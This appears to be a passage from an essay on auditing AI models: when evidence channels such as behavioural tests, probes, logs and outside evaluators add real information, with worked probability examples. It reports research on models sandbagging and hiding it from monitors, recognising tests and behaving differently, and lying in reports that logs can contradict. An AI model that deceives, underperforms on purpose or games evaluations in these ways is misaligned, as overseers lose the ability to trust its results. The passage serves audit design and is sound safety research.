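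AI benchmarks have the same weakness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 behavioural benchmarks and compared the model rankings from 48 of the benchmarks. A benchmark's gender-bias ranking was more similar to its own race-bias ranking than to another benchmark's gender-bias ranking. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

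Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, a widely used measure of bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

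### When two channels are redundant

The table gives a way to decide whether two audit channels are redundant at all. Noise lowers correlations even between perfect duplicates, so the auditor first has to correct for it. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two channels and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities, the estimated correlation without random noise is

$$\rho=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

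For the invented table, this is 0.53/0.90, or about 0.59. Squaring it gives 0.35, so the test and the internal measurement share only about a third of their repeatable variation, which makes them partly redundant. Two channels that measured the same quantity and differed only by random noise would give a value near 1.

Two channels are redundant on a trait if they agree on it about as closely as their reliability allows, and much more closely than they agree across different traits. The second condition guards against treating channels as redundant when they agree for another reason, such as differences in the models' general ability. Desai and colleagues caution that general ability may cause many of the correlations they report.

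Suppose instead that each channel gives consistent results but the two channels disagree. A fixed bias in one channel could explain this, but random noise can't. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities. Both methods may be inadequate. One may measure something other than the trait, and its correlations with other traits may show what it measures. Or the trait may not be a single thing, because the responses are specific to each test.

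BBQ accuracy looks like an example of the second possibility. The credit-scoring results may be an example of the third, since a model's response to the word "female" and its response to the name "Abby" could be separate tendencies with no general "gender bias" behind them. If so, an auditor can't say how often the two tests share errors, because there is no single correct answer to check both against.

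For psychology, Campbell and Fiske ask for some convergence between methods instead of complete agreement, which also seems a sensible standard for audits. They reject the stricter view, proposed by the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, that every method measures its own concept. On that view, no audit channel could confirm another. Incident reports would still be hard to fit into a table like Campbell and Fiske's, because it needs comparable readings from many models and each incident concerns one deployment.

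### How far a more precise claim helps

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that the problem is the vague word "biased". Suppose the claim is instead "Among applications that differ only in the first name, this bank's tool rates men as bad risks at least two points more often than women". This claim is either true or false. Every channel then has the same target, because a reading can have a likelihood ratio above 1 without measuring the claim directly.

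This reply is correct, but the difference in targets still produces errors when a probe is used to test the bank's claim. Suppose that half of all models depend internally on gender, that the claim would be true of 36% of those and 4% of the rest, and that a probe detects the internal dependence perfectly. The claim is then true of 20% of models overall. As a test of the claim, the probe has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 40%, and a flag raises the probability that the claim is true only from 20% to 36%.

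A second perfect probe would add nothing, even if another team built it with different data and a different technique. The two probes would share every error about the bank, and better engineering couldn't remove those errors because neither probe makes any error about the model's internals. The auditor also needs figures like the 36% and 4% for each new claim. Abdullah X's results suggest that the two figures may be almost equal for some claims, in which case the reading carries almost no information.

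Making a claim precise also reduces the need for several channels. The bank can test the claim about first names directly by running the comparison on its own tool. Internal readings are more attractive for conditions that nobody has tried, which a claim about one tool and one set of applications doesn't cover.

A precise claim can still cover many conditions, for example "No instructions that employers now use produce an interview gap above five points". Tests can sample the instructions, internal readings can help auditors choose which ones to try, and one well-documented incident can refute the claim. A clean test doesn't conflict with such an incident, so it would be a mistake to average the two or take a majority vote. The test supports the claim only as far as its instructions resemble the ones in use, and in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding a few details changed the result.

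Someone also has to choose the five points, the groups and the employers. Statistics can't settle those choices, and two auditors who choose differently may reach opposite verdicts about the same model from the same readings.

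## When the system or its developer influences a reading

A model may recognise a test and act differently, and its developer decides much of what auditors examine and publish. Premise 3 accounts for neither influence, because it assumes that auditing a model is like measuring the weather, which doesn't react to a thermometer.

### What changes when a model recognises a test

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. But a model can't behave well only in tests unless it can recognise them. According to Mahran's theory, a model must respond alike to situations it can't tell apart, so if it can't tell a test from ordinary use, it will behave in the test as it ordinarily does.

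Two experiments that Mahran discusses suggest that information about monitoring can change what an auditor sees. Li and colleagues (2025) prompted models to sandbag while another model checked their written reasoning against their answers. When the models did not know about this monitor, it approved 2–6% of their successful sandbagging attempts. When the researchers told the models that a monitor would read everything and asked them to hide the sandbagging, it approved 16–36%. Some of this difference may come from the request to hide rather than from knowing about the monitor. Most models sandbagged successfully less often when they tried to hide it.

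Tice and colleagues (2025) told the model Mistral Large to do its best on a test, but let it find a developer's note that gave it a reason to underperform, which it did. When the researchers deleted a phrase about its answers being monitored, it returned to full performance. This is one result from one model, and it doesn't establish why the model underperformed.

In both experiments the researchers supplied the information about monitoring, but an auditor also has to worry about models that infer it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

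Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's security incidents, the models attacked real systems and wrote that their surroundings were simulated. A model may therefore be more reckless than usual when it believes it is in a test, so test results can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it.

It is also hard to show that a model did not recognise a test. An auditor can count how often the model writes that it is being tested, but it may recognise a test without saying so. If the auditor asks it directly, behavioural tests can expose only one kind of false answer, which Mahran proves for claims about any two situations. If a model falsely claims that it can tell them apart, the auditor can catch it by presenting both, provided they require different replies. But no behavioural test will refute a false claim that it can't, as long as the model behaves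 like one that can't. A probe can reveal that a model represents the difference between a test and ordinary use, but finding nothing proves little if the probe gives the same reading for two different internal states.

### Ten clean tests with one explanation

Suppose 5% of models have a fault, and an auditor runs ten tests in the same format, with similar instructions and the same kind of invented company. A faulty model has a 40% chance of recognising the format, in which case it passes all ten. If it doesn't recognise the format, it still passes each test half the time by luck. Sound models always pass. With $r$ for the chance of recognition and $m$ for the chance of passing an unrecognised test, the chance that a faulty model passes all $n$ tests is

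$$P(\text{all clean}\mid\text{fault})=r+(1-r)\,m^{n}$$

For ten tests this is 40%, so ten clean results lower the probability of a fault only from 5% to 2.1%. An auditor who knew that a single test misses 70% of faulty models, and assumed that the tests were independent, would calculate $0.7^{10}\approx 2.8\%$ instead and put the probability of a fault at 0.15%. The ten tests provide about as much evidence as two and a half independent ones. A thousand more in the same format would still leave the probability above 2%, because they all share the weakness that a model can recognise them as tests.

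Varying the test format helps more here than adding tests in the same format. If the auditor runs five tests in each of two formats, and the model's chance of recognising one format doesn't depend on whether it recognises the other, ten clean results lower the probability of a fault to 0.9%. But it is hard to know whether two formats are independent in this way. A model that recognised Petri's style, for example, could have behaved unusually well in both Anthropic's scenarios and the AI Security Institute's.

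### Altering the model and testing it again

Auditors can also try to remove the model's recognition that it is being tested. One way is to find the pattern in its activations that tracks whether it is in a test, weaken that pattern as the model runs, and repeat the behavioural test. Cyberey and colleagues' bias audits take the same approach with race or gender instead of test recognition.

If a model passes the ordinary test and fails after the alteration, the procedure has produced one joint measurement rather than separate internal and behavioural findings. The alteration gives no reading on its own, and the second test describes only the altered model. Mahran treats a model with changed weights as a different agent from the original, and changed activations seem to call for the same treatment. The evidence about the original model comes from comparing the two test results and explaining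 the difference.

In their main experiments, Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights and measured how their test scores changed. Models doing their best got worse as the noise grew. When models were instructed to underperform, noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. They also tested two models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Noise raised these models' scores without the password, but not appreciably with it.

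Only a rise in the test score after noise is added points to sandbagging. A low score beforehand could come from a weak model or a sandbagging one, and a decent score afterwards doesn't by itself show that the model had been hiding anything. Adding noise without testing the model provides no evidence either.

Mahran argues that a sandbagging model has to notice a cue, such as a missing password, and connect it to a poor answer. Mahran assumes that a small part of the weights does this while most of them support the task, in which case moderate noise will disable the sandbagging first. If so, the recovered answers should match, question by question, the ones the model would have given without sandbagging. Tice and colleagues did not test this. Mahran also predicts a smaller rise in performance on tasks that need more layers of processing, because noise would damage the ability sooner.

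The method can, in principle, reveal things that no ordinary test could. Mahran proves that if a model reproduces a weaker model's behaviour exactly, no behavioural test of the unaltered model can distinguish the two. An auditor who therefore treats weak results as suspicious will mostly flag models that really are weak, as Taylor's auditors did with Yew.

But altering a model can also create the conduct the auditor is looking for, as when honesty steering led AuditBench's models to confess to faults they didn't have. The auditor therefore has to make the same alteration to models known to be sound. Suppose it makes 60% of the faulty models that had passed a test fail it, along with 15% of sound ones. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 5% probability that the model is faulty to 17%. An auditor who counted the alteration and the test as two independent findings, each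 with a ratio of 4, would wrongly arrive at 46%. An equally large alteration in an unrelated direction is another useful control, because it shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

### What a model can hide through a channel it controls

A model's answers and written reasoning are channels whose content the model can control. Mahran's redundancy bound describes what the model can hide through such a channel when the auditor also has other channels.

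Suppose the agent that had to forward a return label did one of three things. It writes the report to the user, but it can't alter the mail log or the record of new files.

| What the agent did | Honest report | Mail log | File record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the real label | "Sent the real label" | Email sent | No new file |
| Sent a forged label | "Sent a forgery" | Email sent | New file |
| Sent nothing | "Sent nothing" | No email | No new file |

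Suppose the auditor has only the report and the mail log. If an agent sent nothing but claims to have sent the real label, the auditor can detect the lie because the log is empty. If the agent sent a forgery and makes the same claim, the auditor can't detect the lie, since the log looks the same for a real label and a forged one. Adding the file record lets the auditor detect this lie too, and so tell all three cases apart.

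The general argument has four steps:

1. The model is in situation $s$. The channels it doesn't control show their true readings for $s$.
2. The model picks any reading it likes for the channel it controls, $j$.
3. The auditor looks for a situation $s'$ that would produce all the readings together, and rejects them if there is none.
4. To pass, the model therefore needs an $s'$ that matches $s$ on every uncontrolled channel. To mislead, it needs an $s'$ that differs from $s$ on channel $j$.

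In symbols, the model can pass off $s$ as $s'$ exactly when

$$s\equiv_U s'\quad\text{and}\quad s\not\equiv_j s'$$

where $\equiv_U$ means that every uncontrolled channel gives the same reading for both situations, and $\not\equiv_j$ means that honest readings on channel $j$ would differ.

This counts directly against premise 1. If the agent always told the truth, its report alone would distinguish all three rows, and by the join criterion the log and the file record would add nothing, so an auditor who avoided duplication would drop both. But when the agent may lie, the auditor's only protection is the information that duplicates its report. A channel unrelated to what the agent reported couldn't expose a lie, because every reading would be consistent with every report.

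Overlap between two sources of evidence is useful when the model controls one but not the other. It also helps to have different kinds of sources that the model doesn't control. A mail log and a file record can expose different lies, while a second copy of the mail log would expose no new ones.

### When the bound fails

The bound holds only if the auditor checks the readings against each other. An auditor who grades the report and the log separately could accept a claim that the log contradicts. Averaging the scores has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent's reassuring report gets a logit of −4 for deception and the contradicting log gets 2. The average is −1, so the agent passes. Averaging worked well for Cunningham and colleagues' probe and text classifier, but it lets a model that controls one score use it to outweigh the other.

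Mahran's channels are also free of noise, so any contradiction proves that the controlled reading is false, but real records have gaps. Suppose the mail log misses 2% of the emails that agents send, and 1% of agents falsely claim to have sent one. Then only about a third of the contradictions are lies. Treating every contradiction as deception would wrongly accuse many honest agents, and dismissing them all as probable logging errors would miss every liar, so the sensible response is to check another record.

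The bound also requires the other channels to keep showing their true readings, whatever the model does with the channel it controls. A log meets this requirement if the agent can't write to it. A probe meets it to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads. Incident reports often don't meet it, because a user who believes the model's lie is less likely to complain.

A model's reasoning and its final answer are harder to classify. One computation produces both, so rewriting the reasoning to conceal something may also change the answer. Mahran notes that such a change can either expose a lie or support it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the monitor compared two channels that the model wrote itself. The bound doesn't cover that case, but the monitor still caught most of the covert attempts.

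Training a model against a source of evidence can also make that source less reliable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds it hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

### What a developer controls

A developer can influence more of an audit than a model can, because the developer often decides which sources of evidence the auditor can use. It grants access, chooses which version the auditor examines, and may remove evidence from the published report.

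A developer's choice of which version to submit can make a test nearly worthless. Suppose every version of a model has the same fault, and a test has an independent 30% chance of missing it in each version. If the developer submits a version at random, the faulty model passes 30% of the time. If the developer first runs the test on five versions and submits one that passes, if any does, the faulty model passes 83% of the time. The same thing happens when a developer tries several versions in good faith and keeps the one with the best results.

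In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works with company equipment and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions.

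OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement in unusual detail and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that Apollo and OpenAI published.

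| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, including internal tools | Varies by assessment; for Transluce, OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
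| Explaining the limits | METR could disclose redactions in its autumn reviews | Apollo and Transluce can explain how limits affected their conclusions |

On paper, METR's access at Anthropic is considerably broader than evaluators' access at OpenAI. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, which presents its agreements as pilots. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

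Transluce will examine at least one internal model but may publish results only about released ones. This restriction matters because the incident at Hugging Face mainly involved an internal prototype. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

A company can also limit assessors' contact with its staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

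Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That gives OpenAI considerable control over what the public learns from them. However, Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers can learn something from a refusal. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

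### Redactions in practice

The effect of redaction varies greatly between reviews. Early in 2026, METR assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know that something is missing.

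Readers of the public version can't reinterpret the redacted evidence, which is a loss in this case because other experts might have read it differently. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A reviewer who sees a company's full report can still check whether the public version misleads, and METR received an unredacted copy for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

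### Independence of interest and independence of error

An evaluator can be independent in two senses. It has independence of interest if it gains nothing from one verdict over another, and independence of error if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the company.

Anthropic defines independence as freedom from conflicts of interest, so evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce likewise takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. By contrast, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI expects outside assessments to protect against blind spots, which requires the assessors' errors to be independent of the developer's.

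An evaluator with no stake in the result can still repeat the company's mistakes if it relies on the company's records. Suppose 20% of faults leave no trace in those records, and any reader overlooks a quarter of the rest. The company then misses 40% of faults. If an outside evaluator reads the same records, and its oversights are independent of the company's, both miss 25% of faults. If the evaluator instead collected its own evidence and had the same 40% miss rate, with errors unrelated to the company's, both would miss 16%. The formula for recognised tests applies here, with $r$ as the share of faults that the records omit, so adding readers of the same records can never reduce the share of missed faults below 20%.

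METR's reviews have combined evidence supplied by the developer with evidence METR gathered itself. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all through the company. It also used its own earlier measurements of how long a software task Claude models could complete. Its new agreement with OpenAI goes further towards making METR's errors independent of the developer's. METR will choose what to investigate within one large training run and run its own searches to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

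Goodfire, by contrast, may be independent of OpenAI in its methods but less so as an organisation. It will use its own tools to study models' internals, so its mistakes may well differ from those of OpenAI's behavioural tests. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

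Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence of interest too. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where such ties could disqualify an auditor, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

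METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. This is some evidence that METR will publish conclusions its host doesn't share, but a mild test, because METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A stronger test would be a finding that gave Anthropic reason to stop a release.

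We would still learn little from such a finding about errors that METR and Anthropic share. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself, since the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. Anthropic objects that some of this evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold particular details, but people with different assumptions then can't check the judgements based on them.

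## How an auditor can choose channels to pair

An auditor who can afford two channels has to choose them before seeing any readings. Comparing the channels with each other isn't enough, because the value of a pair depends on the faults it has to catch. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim, including the conditions it covers.
2. List the ways in which it could be false.
3. Estimate how often each channel misses each kind of fault, and how often it flags sound models.
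4. Calculate the joint miss rate and the false alarm rate of every affordable pair.
5. Before running either channel, decide what each combination of readings will mean, including disagreements.

The second step limits the later ones, since an auditor can't measure a miss rate for a fault that nobody has listed. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend bringing in outsiders explicitly to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

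### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that a model doesn't deceive people who use it for office work, and the auditor lists three ways this could be false. The auditor already has one test suite and can add either a probe or a second suite that another team wrote and that has the same miss rates as the first. All the figures are invented, and the last two columns assume that, within each type of fault, the channels miss faults independently.

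| The model deceives users | Share of faults | Suite misses | Probe misses | Two suites both miss | Suite and probe both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under ordinary pressure | 50% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Only if they are certain customers | 30% | 60% | 30% | 36% | 18% |
| Mostly when it sees no sign of a test | 20% | 90% | 60% | 81% | 54% |
| All faults | 100% | 41% | 46% | 27.5% | 18.7% |

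The probe alone misses more faults than the suite. But it does better on the two types of fault that suites tend to miss, so adding it to a suite leaves fewer faults undetected than adding a second suite. An auditor who knew only the overall miss rates and multiplied them would wrongly favour two suites, because the result is 16.8% for two suites (0.41 × 0.41) and 18.9% for the suite and probe (0.41 × 0.46).

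The choice also depends on the mix of faults. Two suites would miss fewer faults if deception under ordinary pressure made up more than about 84% of the total and the other two types stayed in the same proportion to each other.

False alarms favour the second suite. Suppose each suite flags 5% of sound models and the probe flags 15%. If the auditor flags a model whenever either channel does, two suites flag 9.8% of sound models and the suite and probe flag 19.3%. For 1,000 models, 50 of them faulty, the options compare as follows:

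| Channels | Faults missed | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One suite | 20.5 | 47.5 |
| Two suites | 13.8 | 92.6 |
| Suite and probe | 9.4 | 182.9 |

Adding the second suite catches about 7 more faults and adds 45 false alarms, or 6.7 per extra fault caught. Choosing the probe instead of the second suite catches another 4.4 faults and adds 90 false alarms, or about 20 per extra fault. The suite and probe are therefore the better pair if missing a fault is more than about 20 times as bad as having to investigate a false alarm. Two suites are better if it is between 7 and 20 times as bad, and a second channel isn't worth adding if it is less than 7 times as bad. These thresholds depend on how common faults are. If 20% of models were faulty, the probe would be the better addition once missing a fault was more than about 4 times as bad as investigating a false alarm.

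If an auditor will publish a finding only when both channels flag the model, two suites catch more faults than a suite and a probe (45.5% against 31.7%) and wrongly flag fewer sound models (0.25% against 0.75%).

The auditor might also raise the probe's threshold until it flags only 5% of sound models, which would give the two pairs equal false alarm rates. The suite and probe would still miss fewer faults than the other pair as long as the probe still caught at least 61% of the faults of each type that it caught before.

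### When misses overlap within a type

Independence within each type is a generous assumption for two suites, since a model that recognises one of them as a test may well recognise the other. If two channels miss a type of fault at rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their misses within that type have correlation $r$, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The table applies this to all three types, with false alarms still independent. The last column gives the extra false alarms for each extra fault the auditor catches by choosing the probe over a second suite.

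| Correlation within each type | Two suites miss | Suite and probe miss | False alarms per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.7% | 21 |
| 0.5 between the two suites | 34.3% | 18.7% | 12 |
| 0.3 between the suite and the probe | 27.5% | 23.9% | 49 |

The third row could describe a probe that researchers trained on labels from the suite's own judge. For any one type of fault, two channels together never miss more than the better one misses alone, so the suite and probe miss at most 26% of faults, however much their misses overlap. In this example, that is no more than two suites would miss, but overlap could make the gain too small to justify the probe's false alarms.

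The auditor can estimate $r$ by running both channels on the same models with known faults and counting how often both miss the same fault. Testing each channel on a separate set of models wouldn't provide this count.

### Deciding what a disagreement will mean

The same figures give the probability of a fault after each combination of readings. The suite and probe are again independent within each type, and 5% of models are faulty:

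| Suite | Probe | Probability of a fault | Most likely type, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 69% | Ordinary pressure (71%) |
| Flag | No flag | 25% | Ordinary pressure (82%) |
| No flag | Flag | 8% | Certain customers (57%) |
| No flag | No flag | 1% | No sign of a test (58%) |

When only the suite flags a model, the auditor should examine the flagged answers closely. When only the probe flags it, there is probably no fault, but any real fault is likely to be of a type that the suite handles badly, so the auditor would do better to pose as various kinds of customer than to run the suite again.

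Writing down these responses in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient reading. Taylor's auditors had no such plan for their deception probes, and they dismissed the correct warning about Cedar. The table doesn't cover a contradiction between a model's own report and a record it can't alter. The redundancy bound implies that such a contradiction may itself be evidence of a lie, so the plan needs a separate entry for it.

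### Calibrating on planted faults

Researchers can only measure real miss rates on models whose faults they already know. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two sound models. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

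Used alone, the automated tester identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of summaries into a report and average scores. A miss rate measured on single transcripts would therefore have been much too low for the final report. Calibration should cover the whole procedure, including how people or software combine the readings.

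The choice of sound models for comparison also matters. The two in this experiment misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues report that the automated tester would have identified the saboteurs on its own if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of miss rates. Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a channel misses 6 of 20 planted faults, its true miss rate could be from about 12% to 54%, which is wide enough to change the choice in the worked example. Repeated runs on one model don't solve this. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 64 times with each tool on each type of behaviour, but on only four models. The runs give a good estimate of how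 reliably a tool exposes the fault in those four models, but a much weaker estimate of how reliably it would do so in a fifth.

### Whether planted faults are too easy

The main objection to this method is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this about their own benchmark, because they trained each behaviour into a model explicitly and narrowly. They cite earlier research that found such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerges from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Treutlein's saboteurs were probably even easier to find than the behaviours in Sheshadri's benchmark, because all of them committed overt sabotage some of the time.

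Defenders of testing with planted faults can reply that an auditor choosing between channels needs to know which one misses fewer faults, not the exact miss rate of each. If natural faults are harder for every channel to detect, the channel that did best on planted faults should still do best on natural ones.

This reply is partly right. Suppose each channel in the worked example is half as likely to catch each type of fault when the faults are natural. The suite and probe would still miss fewer faults than two suites, but only slightly fewer (51.4% compared with 52.4%). The probe would add about 190 false alarms for each extra fault it caught, up from 21, so most auditors would now choose the second suite.

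The reply fails if planting makes faults easier for one channel to catch but not the others. Interpretability tools are most likely to be that channel, given the research Sheshadri and colleagues cite. If the probe caught natural faults at half the rate it catches planted ones, and the suites' rates stayed the same, a suite and a probe together would miss 29.9% of natural faults, compared with 27.5% for two suites.

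AuditBench provides some evidence that such comparisons depend on how a fault is planted. The investigator's average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest class of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both classes had the same 14 behaviours. The ranking of tools also changed, with internal tools doing better than ordinary chat on one class and worse on others. An auditor should therefore plant each type of fault in several ways and be wary of a pair that does best under only one of them.

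An auditor could also run a new channel on natural faults that have already been found and count how many it catches. For example, in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some mild misaligned behaviours that the company's alignment assessment hadn't caught. There are few such cases, though, and they don't include faults that every existing channel misses.

The same is true of faults that nobody thought to plant. If 10% of faults belong to no listed type and both channels miss all of them, the joint miss rate of the suite and the probe rises from 18.7% to 26.8%.

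### Two lines of argument for one claim

Two channels calibrated on the same planted faults both rely on the assumption that natural faults resemble the planted ones. Safety engineers have studied shared assumptions in multi-legged arguments, where two or more lines of evidence, called legs, support the same claim. The safety case for the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used such an argument.

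Bloomfield and Littlewood treat each leg of an argument as some evidence plus the assumptions it needs to support the claim (*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, 2004, a later version of their 2003 conference paper *Multi-Legged Arguments*). In their example, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. This gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they do, the doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can't reduce that doubt below 1%.

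A second leg can, if it rests on a different assumption. Let $\alpha$ be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumption is true, $p$ the probability that the assumption is false, and $r$ the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood derive these upper limits:

$$\text{one leg: }\ \alpha(1-p)+p\qquad\text{two legs: }\ \alpha(1-r)+r$$

With $\alpha$ and $p$ both at 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence. Two legs give 89.1% if $r$ is 1%, as it is when the assumptions are independent, and 85.5% if $r$ is 5%. If the two assumptions are always false together, the second leg adds no confidence. These lower limits are cautious because the calculation treats two sound legs as no better than one and counts the claim as false whenever both assumptions are false.

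An auditor might pair behavioural tests that find no deception with a probe that finds no sign of it. Relying on the tests assumes that the model didn't recognise them, and relying on the probe assumes that it responds to deception in this model. Both channels may also depend on the same written definition of deception, used by the tests' judge and by the people who labelled the probe's training examples. If that definition leaves out evasive wording, both channels can miss it.

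In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a fuller model with one leg from testing and one from a proof that the program matches its specification. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large gain, though multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

They also show how much shared doubt can matter. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The final doubt is 0.02% if the testers' standard for judging the program's output is sure to be right whenever the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if the standard is sure to be wrong too.

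### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can also make a claim less probable. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure cut confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%. Such a long run could mean that the system is excellent or that the testers' standard can't detect failures. In this example, the run made the second explanation so much more likely that overall confidence fell.

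An auditor could find that a perfect test score makes a fault more likely. Suppose 5% of models have a fault. Sound models usually make a few careless mistakes on a long test, so only 10% of them get a perfect score. But 40% of faulty models get one, because they recognise the test and answer more carefully. A perfect score then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 17%.

Two legs that each raise confidence can give less confidence together than one of them gives alone. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence starts at 80.0%. A successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%, and successful tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%.

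The reason is that a successful proof can suggest that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every program passes a check against a wrong specification. In this example, few programs would pass against a correct one, so a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the standard for judging the tests is usually wrong too, so the clean test results are then much weaker evidence.

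Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs this example assumes, such as near certainty at the start that the specification is correct. Their model is also much simpler than a real safety case. But it shows that a clean result does not always count in a system's favour. An auditor can check for this problem in advance by asking whether a clean result would be more likely if the channel were broken.

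### Use in AI safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes growing interest in safety cases for frontier AI since 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute made them part of its research agenda. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" for the documents it recommends that companies require before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

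Many of these arguments need all their parts to hold, so each extra part adds doubt. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment, with just seven components, of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expect to be very hard to achieve. They suggest that several diverse arguments for a single claim might help.

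The possible gain is large. If each component had two independent legs, and held whenever at least one was sound, about 92% confidence in each leg would be enough for 95% confidence in the whole fragment. But a correlation of only 0.1 between the doubts about the two legs would lower that 95% to about 90%.

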